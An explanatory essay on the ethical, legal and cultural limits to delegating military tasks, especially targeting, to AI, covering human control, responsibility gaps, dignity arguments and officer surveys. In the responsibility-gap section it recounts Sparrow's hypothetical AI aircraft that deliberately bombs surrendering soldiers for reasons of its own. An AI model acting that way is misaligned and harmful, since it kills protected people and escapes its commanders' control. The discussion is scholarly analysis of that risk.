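# Cultural and ethical limits on delegating tasks to AI in military operations

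## What it means to hand a military task to an AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, schedule supplies, plan missions and propose targets, and in some weapons to select and attack targets. Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it authority to make a decision or carry out the task within stated limits, while a person remains responsible for the result. How much authority the system should have depends partly on whether the software is good enough. But soldiers, lawyers and governments also refuse to delegate some tasks that a machine might do well, and they disagree about which ones. Their limits come from the law of armed conflict, moral conviction, the habits of particular services, and officers' views of their own job.

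International rules on autonomous weapons are still limited. In September 2026 a group of government experts, working under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on elements for a possible future instrument. Two months later the treaty's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

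### Delegation, tool use and design

A soldier who steers a drone with a joystick is using it as a tool, because the soldier decides every turn. *Delegation Architectures*, Miller's paper on unmanned military vehicles, contrasts this direct control with delegation, in which a supervisor sets the aim and gives a subordinate some authority over how to reach it, as in ordinary human management. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility, must know what the subordinate can and cannot do, and sets a "window of control authority" within which the subordinate may act. The supervisor can narrow this window by requiring the subordinate to check back before certain actions, but each check returns some of the work to the supervisor.

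Miller lists five ways to delegate: state a goal, prescribe a plan, rule out certain actions, require others, or set priorities for situations nobody can foresee. A prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft shows how these combine. The operator picks "Airfield Denial" from a menu and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. These five selections can be enough, because the software already has a model of what such a mission involves (flying in, attacking, flying out) and fills in the rest. It reports back if the plan is impossible, for instance if the targets are beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The operator can also go down several levels of detail and set formation and altitude, so the amount delegated may change from one mission to the next.

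Delegation differs from a division of labour fixed in advance because the supervisor chooses what to hand over. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) quotes this distinction from Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 article *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, which treats a division of work made before operation as part of the system's design and one made by a supervisor during operation as delegation. Horowitz and colleagues add that work in defence may often not count as true delegation by this test, since institutions settle procedures and responsibilities long before anyone acts. The worry is fair, because an officer whose software ranks incoming threats may never have decided to hand over the ranking if engineers and procurement officials made that decision years earlier.

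Definitions of delegation written for civilian AI agents differ on whether responsibility and accountability are transferred along with authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes only the authority to execute a task, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes all three. Armed forces cannot adopt the broader definition. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states parties to the weapons convention have affirmed that people must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. One dispute about killing by machine is whether a commander can fairly be blamed for a choice nobody could predict.

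### One strike, step by step

Suppose a brigade is looking for a rocket launcher that keeps firing from farmland. Its staff must find a possible target, identify it, assess the likely harm to civilians, approve an attack, strike, and review the result. US Army doctrine describes a similar cycle of deciding, detecting, delivering and assessing. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the doctrine leaves final approval and the acceptable level of risk to commanders.

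Software can serve in this sequence as a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. Such systems date back to the 1970s, when they used complex decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

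How much a person still does depends on that person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. For the rocket launcher, the differences might look like this:

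| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software flags a vehicle in drone video; an analyst decides whether to look closer | Software redirects the drone; the analyst can call it back | The weapon searches a set area alone |
| Identify | Software suggests "launcher"; the analyst confirms or rejects | The label stands unless the analyst objects | The label stands |
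| Assess civilian harm | Software estimates the blast and who is nearby; an officer judges whether the harm is excessive | Software applies limits that the officer set earlier; the officer watches for changes | The limits set before launch apply, whatever has changed since |
| Approve | A commander says yes or no | The commander holds a veto | The decision to launch was the approval |
| Strike | The weapon fires after the yes | The weapon fires unless someone stops it | The weapon fires |
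| Review | Software compares images; people judge the result | People also check whether the supervisor had time to object | People reconstruct events from whatever records survive |

Supervision "on the loop" (the middle column) may give a person less control than it appears to. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between being on and out of the loop as one of degree, and cites the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Phalanx may allow human control, but a person cannot monitor and react at anything like its speed, and the power to veto an engagement is of little use if it ends before the supervisor has understood it.

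The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is no clearer. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, places autonomous weapons in the execution phase of targeting and decision support across several phases, but adds that the two can blur in practice. At a session summarised in the Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction*, the researcher Klaudia Klonowska instead drew the line according to whether the software can connect its data processing to the use of force, regardless of any human in between. The UN experts' description also depends on what a system can do. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, read literally, this description could include sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed an autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems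 in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that the debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons. The literal reading would bring some decision support into it.

A more useful test for delegation may be whether personnel or the system chose the target. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the expert group's chair distinguishes a specific group of targets that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A brigade that orders an attack on any launcher in a valley, rather than on a particular launcher behind a barn, lets the system choose the target, and the weapon then stays within the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon.

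International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires forces to do what is feasible beforehand to verify the target and spare civilians. These duties also bind defenders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points to Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, which defines an "attack" as an act of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or defence".

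The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that planners may consider the output of target-recognition or damage-estimation systems, but holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, because no technical indicator can replace the judgment that harm would be excessive. Governments have agreed on a looser requirement of control and human judgment, which was among the agreed elements when the chair presented the September report to states preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had already formally stated that it does not interpret this as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

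### Tasks that involve no force

Most military work does not involve shooting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how decision-support software could help resupply artillery units with ammunition and routinely assign aircraft to missions. It concluded that software could make both tasks faster and more flexible, with fewer staff and without loss of human judgment. In an older use, software sorts raw intelligence reports and combines scattered data into one picture of the battlefield. In casualty care, a system might rank the wounded by urgency or suggest a treatment to a medic.

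Military tasks that don't involve using force look easier to delegate to AI, and often are, but they can still have deadly consequences. Software that sorts intelligence performs the "find" step of a strike, a resupply plan determines which artillery battery can fire the next day, and a patient can die because of a bad casualty ranking when a better one would have saved them.

### Three senses of culture

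National culture covers values and habits common in a country, such as deference to rank or confidence in public institutions. Organisational culture is how a particular armed force works day to day, including how much discretion juniors get and what happens to someone who reports a mistake. Professional culture is the ethos that officers share as officers, including the belief that each is personally responsible for any use of force they order.

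Confusing these kinds of culture leads to bad explanations. If officers from two very different countries refuse the same task, their profession may explain more than their nationality. If a navy and an army from one country disagree, nationality alone cannot explain the difference. A government's diplomatic position is weak evidence of culture in any sense, since it also reflects interests. At the September meeting, Austria called for negotiations on a protocol and said humans must always remain in control, while Russia endorsed human control but wanted states to choose its form and saw no case for new restrictions. We can't infer from either position which tasks an Austrian or a Russian captain would hand over to an AI system.

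### What moves people to delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, made an early attempt to explain which tasks people want to delegate to AI, though not in a military setting. They proposed four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk (who is accountable, how uncertain the outcome is, and how bad a failure would be), and trust in the AI's ability and in its fit with the person's values. They then surveyed American crowdworkers on 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to jury duty. Respondents chose among doing the task alone, leading with AI help, letting the AI lead with human help, and full automation.

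Respondents most often chose to lead the task themselves with AI help, and none of the 100 tasks had an average response of full automation. Lubars and Tan use "human in the loop" only for cases where the AI leads and consults the person, which is narrower than the military sense. Trust mattered most, with belief in the machine's ability correlating with willingness to delegate at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. People were less willing to delegate tasks that need social skill or creativity. No component of risk or motivation showed a significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. This is surprising, but it is weak evidence that risk is irrelevant, since each task drew only about five answers per version and respondents had nothing at stake.

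*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a newer civilian survey about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It questioned 289 US adults between April and July 2026, using 45 everyday scenarios. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents handed over the whole task in only 15 percent of answers. Trust was again the strongest predictor, with each additional point on a five-point scale associated with roughly half a point more automation. Respondents also chose more automation when they had already used AI for the same task or expected savings, and less when they feared losing something fulfilling. The task's effect on other people's well-being made no independent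 difference, which is similar to the odd 2019 finding on risk.

Wheeler and colleagues describe the overall preference as "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the consequential steps. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. The idea fits a targeting cell well, since staff might let software search and plan while a commander keeps the power to approve. The evidence for this preference is weaker than the phrase suggests. Only 8.8 percent of the usable written answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final say, and people who wanted no AI at all never saw that question. Most of the sample also already liked AI, and no scenario involved an enemy or a chain of command.

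### Acceptance, reliance and permission

Surveys like these measure what people say they would delegate, and even their stated answers depend on the question. In the 2020 wave of the American public surveys that Horowitz and colleagues analysed, support for autonomous weapons averaged 2.03 on a four-point scale, the lowest of four technologies, but rose to 2.31 when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security. Self-driving cars showed the reverse pattern, with support averaging 2.41 and willingness to ride in one averaging 2.19.

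Observed reliance is how people respond to a system's advice, which researchers measure by giving people a recommendation and recording whether they follow it. People err both by following bad advice they could have caught (automation bias) and by rejecting advice at least as good as the alternative (algorithm aversion). Someone who says in a survey that machines should never identify targets may still accept a machine's target label when working late at night.

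Institutional permission is a matter of law, doctrine and orders, and it can be far stricter than either opinion or technology would require. David Deptula recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of US Central Command had to approve every bomb dropped in the country. Deptula blames such restrictions, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Permission can also be stricter on paper than in practice. If the rules require a commander's approval but the commander accepts every recommendation unread, someone who studied only the rules would miss that a human decides almost nothing.

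## Why the decision to kill is treated differently from other tasks

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours in, he learned from intercepted radio traffic that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

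He thinks AI might have prevented the mistake by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he wants machines only to inform such decisions, never to make them. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. Close combat on the ground is different because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

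Khowst is an awkward case for this conclusion, since people made every judgment in it and got it wrong. That makes it a useful test of the arguments for and against letting machines kill. The test is limited because nobody died, the victims were on Ramos's own side, and he wrote the account himself seventeen years later.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated two questions that people in this debate often mix up. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines would follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers do. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should have the power to decide to kill even if they would. Heyns (2017) points out in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that many people stop after the first question. Making machines accurate enough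 would remove an objection about accuracy but not an objection about who may decide to kill.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctioned. The system had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that here nobody could fairly stand trial:

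1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because a truly autonomous system can make choices they neither controlled nor predicted.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the system's choice of target without determining it.
4. The machine cannot, because answering for a crime means being open to punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
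5. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and nobody fairly deserves the blame. Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, for two reasons. The first is that accepting responsibility for a death is the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. The second is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits.

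Ramos claimed responsibility for Khowst immediately, but claiming responsibility is different from deserving blame, so there may still be a responsibility gap. Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, holds that blame requires awareness of the situation, the ability to intervene, and freedom to decide. A person misinformed by others is not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. Ramos could have withheld permission to fire, but all his sources misled him, so by Devitt's conditions he may have deserved no blame. The same may be true of the snipers if they honestly reported what they thought they saw.

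So soldiers without any AI can also cause wrongful harm for which nobody deserves blame. This does not refute Sparrow, who writes that accidents happen in war and whose principle rules out only those means of fighting that typically leave nobody to blame.

A more direct reply to Sparrow is that the weapon he imagines makes no sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) objects that he describes a machine that makes genuine decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. If the decisions are not genuine, they belong to the people behind the machine. A blog version of the argument, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers, who make real choices that their adult commanders do not control but are too young to deserve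 punishment for them. If children can be in this position, the idea of a machine in it is at least coherent.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin notes that engineers do not use "autonomy" to mean free will, as philosophers do. A weapon that is autonomous only in the engineer's sense seems more like artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the fire is responsible because he accepted that risk. Sparrow himself agreed in 2007 that existing weapons were still autonomous only in this sense.

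Others have suggested that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible would be unfair, though it seems less unfair if the officer volunteered. States can also be held responsible, and Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, wants them to answer for how they design and use these systems. A state can pay compensation and change its methods, but it cannot go to prison, and philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be morally guilty.

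A more accurate weapon would kill fewer people wrongly, but someone would still have to answer for those it did kill, so better accuracy would not close the responsibility gap. Sparrow's objection is therefore one of principle, though it applies only to weapons that really do choose independently of the people who launch them.

### Being killed without anyone weighing one's life

The argument from dignity applies even to autonomous weapons that make no mistakes. Its first premise is that nobody may kill a person, even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, unless a human being has considered whether that particular killing is justified. Its second is that an autonomous weapon kills without anyone having considered this. If both premises are true, killing someone with such a weapon wrongs them.

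Asaro bases the first premise on law and on how armies delegate. A general can pass authority to a colonel and a colonel to a captain, but each recipient is a responsible person, and each superior must keep overseeing the one below. A machine is not a responsible person, so authority cannot be passed to it. In his view this holds even for a machine that performs measurably better than people.

Heyns compares programming an autonomous weapon to imposing a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria has decided to kill people without considering their individual cases, and many lawyers regard this as a violation of the right to life. He argues that programming the weapon likewise means deciding in advance, from hypothetical cases, who will die.

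The obvious reply is that older weapons don't weigh lives either. Mines, which kill whoever steps on them, are a poor example, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines and Sparrow considers them immoral partly because nobody decides whom they kill. Artillery is a stronger example because most people accept it, even though the gunner may have no idea who is at the target and the officer who orders the barrage may know little about them.

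Heyns can answer the artillery objection because he requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not necessarily before every release of force. The officer who ordered the barrage did deliberate about that place and time. But this answer also permits some autonomous weapons. A commander who sends one against a tank column in an empty valley for ten minutes may have thought about the attack as carefully as the artillery officer did. Heyns's version of the argument then rules out only launches so open-ended that nobody considered the people they might kill. Asaro requires an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", a stricter standard that artillery may not always meet.

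Other writers sympathetic to the argument hesitate to rely on it. Sharkey (2018) observes that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity, that the concept is ambiguous, and that opponents of autonomous weapons would do better to combine several objections. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls Asaro's position "Prohibitionism" and leaves open whether such weapons could, under some conditions, meet a basic standard of respect. Another defence rests on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies, but it is still seriously wrong because it expresses contempt. If most people see killing by robot as contemptuous, it may be wrong for the same reason. That would explain why the public reacts so strongly, but the objection would weaken if people got used to the idea.

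At Khowst a human made the decision, and that did not protect the two men who were wounded. Ramos may have thought hard about the enemy fighters he believed were on the ridge, but he could not have weighed the lives of the Rangers his men hit, because he did not know they were there. Human deliberation may be a form of respect for the intended target, but it protects other people only if the person deciding has the facts right.

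### Context and moral reasons

Other arguments concern what machines can do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes two of them to the philosopher Duncan Purves and his colleagues, and rejects both. According to one, killing permissibly takes moral judgment, which nobody can write down as a set of rules, and machines can only follow rules, so they will kill impermissibly.

Asaro illustrates the difficulty with the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply these conditions, a soldier has to work out what someone intends, for instance whether that person is fighting for the enemy or defending his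 family. Asaro contrasts this with chess, whose rules don't need interpretation.

This is a prediction that machines will make mistakes, and it fails if they stop making them. It has already lost some force because current AI systems learn from examples rather than relying on hand-written rules. Ramos makes a similar prediction when he writes that "AI computes; it does not judge" and that more data will not fix this. He may be right about a city street in wartime, but only testing could show it, and good performance by the machines would count against him.

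The other argument from Purves and colleagues is that killing is permissible only when the killer acts for the right reasons, that machines cannot act for moral reasons, and that machines therefore may not kill, however good their record. A soldier who spares a family only because he has run out of ammunition has done nothing admirable, and on this view a machine's conduct can never be more admirable than his. The first premise is demanding, though. The law judges soldiers mostly by what they did and what they knew, and an attack on a lawful target does not become a crime just because the gunner wanted a promotion.

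Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, thinks objections of this sort treat the weapon too much like a person, as though it "decided" to kill the way a human does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the objections don't depend on this assumption. A machine is taking over a role that people had thought required human judgment, and this change matters morally however the machine works. That argument seems correct, but it supports scrutinizing the change more than banning it.

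The best-known reply to all these doubts compares machines with real soldiers. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than people do, and that they could reduce civilian deaths without being perfect. According to a New York Times report reposted in Episcopal Café's *Giving combat drones ethical judgment*, he points out that engineers can build robots without anger and without the instinct for self-preservation that can make people lash out in fear. Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well.

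Arkin says robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to take in new information more readily when it matches what one already expects. At Khowst, Ramos's men were many hours into a fight. If they knew about the intercepts, they were expecting an approaching enemy, and this may have shaped what the snipers saw, though Ramos does not say so. Software might have done no better, because a program that treats radio intercepts as evidence of nearby fighters would also be more likely to label a distant figure as hostile. Arkin's reply refutes the assumption that human judgment is safe, but it does not show that a machine would have judged this ridge correctly. Asaro also notes that remote control takes soldiers out of danger, and so relieves much of their fear, without automating the decision to fire.

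### A duty to use the better machine

If machines did spare civilians, there would be an argument for requiring their use. The legal duty of precaution extends to the choice of weapon, so if an available autonomous weapon would achieve the same military result as a platoon while killing fewer civilians, the commander ought to use it. In a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes, Jakob Kellenberger of the Red Cross acknowledged that the law might require commanders to consider remote-controlled weapons or robots for this reason, although he doubted that anyone could program a weapon to follow the law reliably. Deptula, in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, goes further and calls a ban counterproductive, arguing that responsibly designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical.

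Unlike the objections, the argument for a duty to use AI gets stronger as machines improve. But Asaro writes that if a machine can tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, armies should have it advise the soldier. They could then meet the duty to use AI without letting it decide whether to kill. An advisory system fits the Khowst case well, because Ramos had time to hear from his snipers and machine gunners before he gave the order, and so probably had time for a warning from a computer.

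Leaving the decision to kill to a person works less well when waiting for that person would remove the benefit of automation. Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human reactions and noted that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would allow full autonomy for certain defensive weapons that attack objects, such as incoming missiles, but would restrict it for weapons that kill people. It also gives arguments of principle priority over arguments from consequences.

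The remaining case is weapons aimed at people when requiring human approval would lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns holds that the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy even if it could save many lives. He also doubts that it is enough for a machine to perform as well as soldiers. Other soldiers usually judge those accused of wrongdoing and tend to be lenient, and holding machines to the same standard would extend that leniency to them. In these situations, his position would mean more civilian deaths. The case for accepting that is strong while nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are better at sparing civilians in crowded places. If someone showed that they were much better, it would be hard to explain to the families of the dead why a person had to make the decision.

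### When the software only recommends

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision seems to answer most of these arguments, which concern weapons that act alone, but Sparrow did not think it fully answered his. He described software that shows fighter pilots moving icons labeled as friend or foe. If a label is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. The responsibility gap therefore extends to decision support whenever the person relies on a judgment they cannot check.

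The argument from dignity can also apply to decision-support systems, which leave a person to approve the strike. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* discusses these systems together with weapons. Asaro says a human approver would need enough time to deliberate, suitable training, good information, and accountability for the result. Someone with little training who confirms a stream of targets on a screen "may be no better than an automaton", he writes. In that case, as with an autonomous weapon, nobody has weighed the victim's life. The claim that machines cannot act for moral reasons is weaker here, provided the person approving the strike has reasons of their own.

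Two further worries apply to advisory software at least as much as to autonomous weapons. The first is deskilling. People keep their judgment sharp by using it, and they use it less when software supplies the answers. Approving those answers well takes the same judgment, so the human check gets weaker the longer people rely on the software. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, raises this problem for military planning and recommends exercises in which the AI makes plausible but flawed recommendations. The second worry is a moral version of this loss. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that organising killing as a system dehumanises the people who run the system as well as its targets, and cites colonial warfare and genocide as examples of systematic violence.

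Making machines more reliable does not prevent deskilling and may make it worse, since an operator who almost never sees an error gets little practice at catching one. But deskilling only matters if the human check is worth keeping. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths could accept the loss of skill once machines outperform the people checking them, while someone persuaded by Heyns or Asaro could not.

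The other worry is that blame will fall on people who had no real control. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Armed forces tend to blame civilian deaths on a few bad apples, who kill deliberately, or mad ones, who have lost the ability to decide. Devitt writes of "cooked apples", good soldiers whose institution has put them in situations where they cannot decide well. Devitt builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces too often treat civilian deaths as accidents when their own rules, procedures and training are the cause.

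In a hypothetical version of the Khowst case, a program, rather than snipers and machine gunners, marks the figures on the ridge as hostile, and Ramos has a few seconds to accept or reject the label. He accepts it, two Rangers are hurt, and he tells his commander, as he did in 2009, that it was his decision. That statement is now less true, because he had no way to question the label as he could have questioned a sniper about exactly what the sniper saw. Much of the responsibility now belongs to whoever accepted the software for service, told him to trust it and set the time limit.

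Operators may also suffer for this. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how work in human-machine teams could contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe an opposite effect, a "moral buffer" that makes people feel less responsible when a machine comes between them and the act. The same operator could experience both, feeling little when approving an attack but becoming deeply distressed after learning who died.

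At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026). In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that policy should define human judgment for the whole process of an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do once an autonomous weapon is active. This would also cover the people whose earlier choices leave an operator only a few seconds to judge a target the system has labeled.

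Australian artillery units already require a human check on a technology older than AI. They let a computer calculate how to aim the guns because it is faster. Before they fire, according to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, someone must verify the result independently and by hand, against maps and safety limits. The check keeps the skill in use and gives the person who approves the fire a basis for taking responsibility for it. It also takes time, and it is possible only because a person can still do the calculation.

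## Which tasks officers in Finland, Australia and the United States say they would hand over

Philosophers and lawyers have written most of the arguments about letting machines kill people, and there are only a handful of surveys of the officers who would command such machines. Many of the officers surveyed agree that a person should make the decision to kill, but they talk more about accuracy than about dignity, and some worry that an enemy will automate first.

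The surveys measured stated willingness rather than behaviour, and each asked different questions. Finnish officers judged general statements about AI, Australian cadets said whether they would deploy beside an armed robot, and American officers rated their trust in hypothetical technologies. The percentages therefore can't show whether one country's officers are more willing to delegate than another's.

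### Finnish officers on orders, monitoring and the operational picture

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students of Finland's General Staff Officer course in 2023 and 2025. They received 134 answers, a response rate of 69 percent. The respondents came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and had typically served for ten to fifteen years. Each rated six statements, three of them about AI, on a five-point scale, and about 68 percent also explained their ratings in writing.

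The officers had to assume that the law was no obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. This removed two easy reasons for refusing, so the remaining objections should be moral, professional or technical. An officer who agreed under these assumptions might still refuse if the law were unsettled or allies disapproved.

One statement was that advanced AI could independently manage "precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers". Many officers objected to AI making decisions that involved human lives, lethal force or legal liability. Several cited criminal law as well as ethics, even though they were supposed to assume that the law allowed this use of AI. Their legal concern may be valid, because a law that permits a system does not settle who is criminally liable when it kills the wrong people.

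Others could imagine exceptions. Some wrote that an AI could issue an order as well as a person could when the situation leaves practically no choice, such as, perhaps, an order to take cover from incoming fire. Another suggestion was that AI could command autonomous systems but not people. Some officers thought the technology was still too immature, and many found it hard to say what would count as a "limited" operation.

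Officers objected much less to AI that helps a commander plan. They thought software could realistically model options and risks, assemble a picture of the situation and propose command structures. Several therefore disliked the second statement, that armed forces should confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring. They called such a limit harmful and a deliberate weakening of one's own performance, and wanted to set limits case by case according to reliability, security and usability. Those who favoured the restriction cited the current state of AI and people's ability to think originally.

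The third statement was that the officer could rely directly on a common operational picture produced by AI. This is a shared view of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing, in this case across domains such as land, air and cyberspace. Some officers thought an AI would often produce a better picture than a person, because it can combine far more data and may make fewer mistakes. But many would rely on it only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved itself in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Many also wanted a person to interpret the result.

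These conditions are sensible. Compiling a picture of the situation does not itself involve giving orders or firing weapons, but a commander who believes a false picture can give a disastrous order in good faith, as Ramos did at Khowst.

Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stays on the loop. In many of the comments they report, however, officers want more human control than that. For example, an officer who wants people always to have the last word is describing a human in the loop.

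Turunen and Keinonen also argue that the decision stays with a human in any case, because a commander who chooses to use an AI-operated weapon has already made it. Heyns allows something similar in his reply about artillery. This argument may be right for a short attack on a known target, but it would not satisfy an officer who wants a person to decide on each use of lethal force.

### The change in autumn 2025

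By autumn 2025 the answers about restricting AI to routine tasks had changed significantly, and most now favoured using AI fully and as widely as possible. The officers' main reason was that limits would give the adversary the advantage. Some added that not every actor is as rational as Western countries, and that others would develop military AI whatever Finland did. Turunen and Keinonen identify the adversary as Russia, and conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" if this gives its enemy a significant advantage.

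The officers surveyed in 2025 came from different course cohorts than those surveyed earlier, so the change may reflect differences between the groups rather than anyone changing their mind. The change also concerned a rule confining all AI to monitoring. An officer can reject that rule and still refuse to let AI order soldiers into an attack, and Turunen and Keinonen report no comparable change in views on orders.

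The argument about the adversary would also support handing over any task that the enemy automates with some success, because it doesn't depend on whether an AI does that task well. The officers reasoned in a similar way about cyber operations with uncertain consequences. They would take more risks when defending the state's existence and be more cautious on the offensive. If that carries over to AI, officers may abandon a limit they endorse in peacetime soon after a war starts going badly.

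### Australian cadets and the armed robot

Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, almost all aged between 18 and 24. The researchers asked them whether they would be willing to deploy on a combat mission in a team with "potentially lethal robots", which they described at four levels of independence.

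At the lowest level, where a human operator controlled every function, only 3.3 percent of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. At the second level, where the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself under human control, the figure was 6 percent. Opinion changed much more at the third level, where the robot could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight. There, 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing, but many more were unsure than at the lower levels.

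The fourth robot could set its own tasks in any environment, learn from its mistakes and work without any human input. Of the cadets, 13.2 percent were fully willing to deploy with it. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority refused, but the share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was about 47 percent when weighted by the size of each service. It was 41.9 percent among navy midshipmen, 48.2 percent among army cadets and 50 percent among air force cadets. Refusal was the most common response, but many cadets were undecided.

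Twenty-seven cadets objected even to a robot under complete human control, which is a little odd because Australian forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt infer that the idea of a lethal robot puts some people off whatever the machine can do, and they recommend training to dispel myths. They may be right about these 27, but their explanation is less convincing for the hundreds who objected to the more independent robots. The descriptions left out what the robot would shoot at, and a cadet could sensibly accept an automatic gun that shoots down missiles but refuse one that targets people.

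The cadets also rated how much 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks influenced their views. Among the risks, accuracy ranked first, with over 86 percent calling it important, followed by safety at 83 percent and loss of human control at 75.5 percent. Accountability was important to 59.4 percent and somewhat important to another 29.1 percent. Damage to command authority (53.8 percent) and to unit cohesion (45.4 percent) ranked lower. The risk cadets most often rated unimportant was that autonomous systems could conflict with the armed forces' values.

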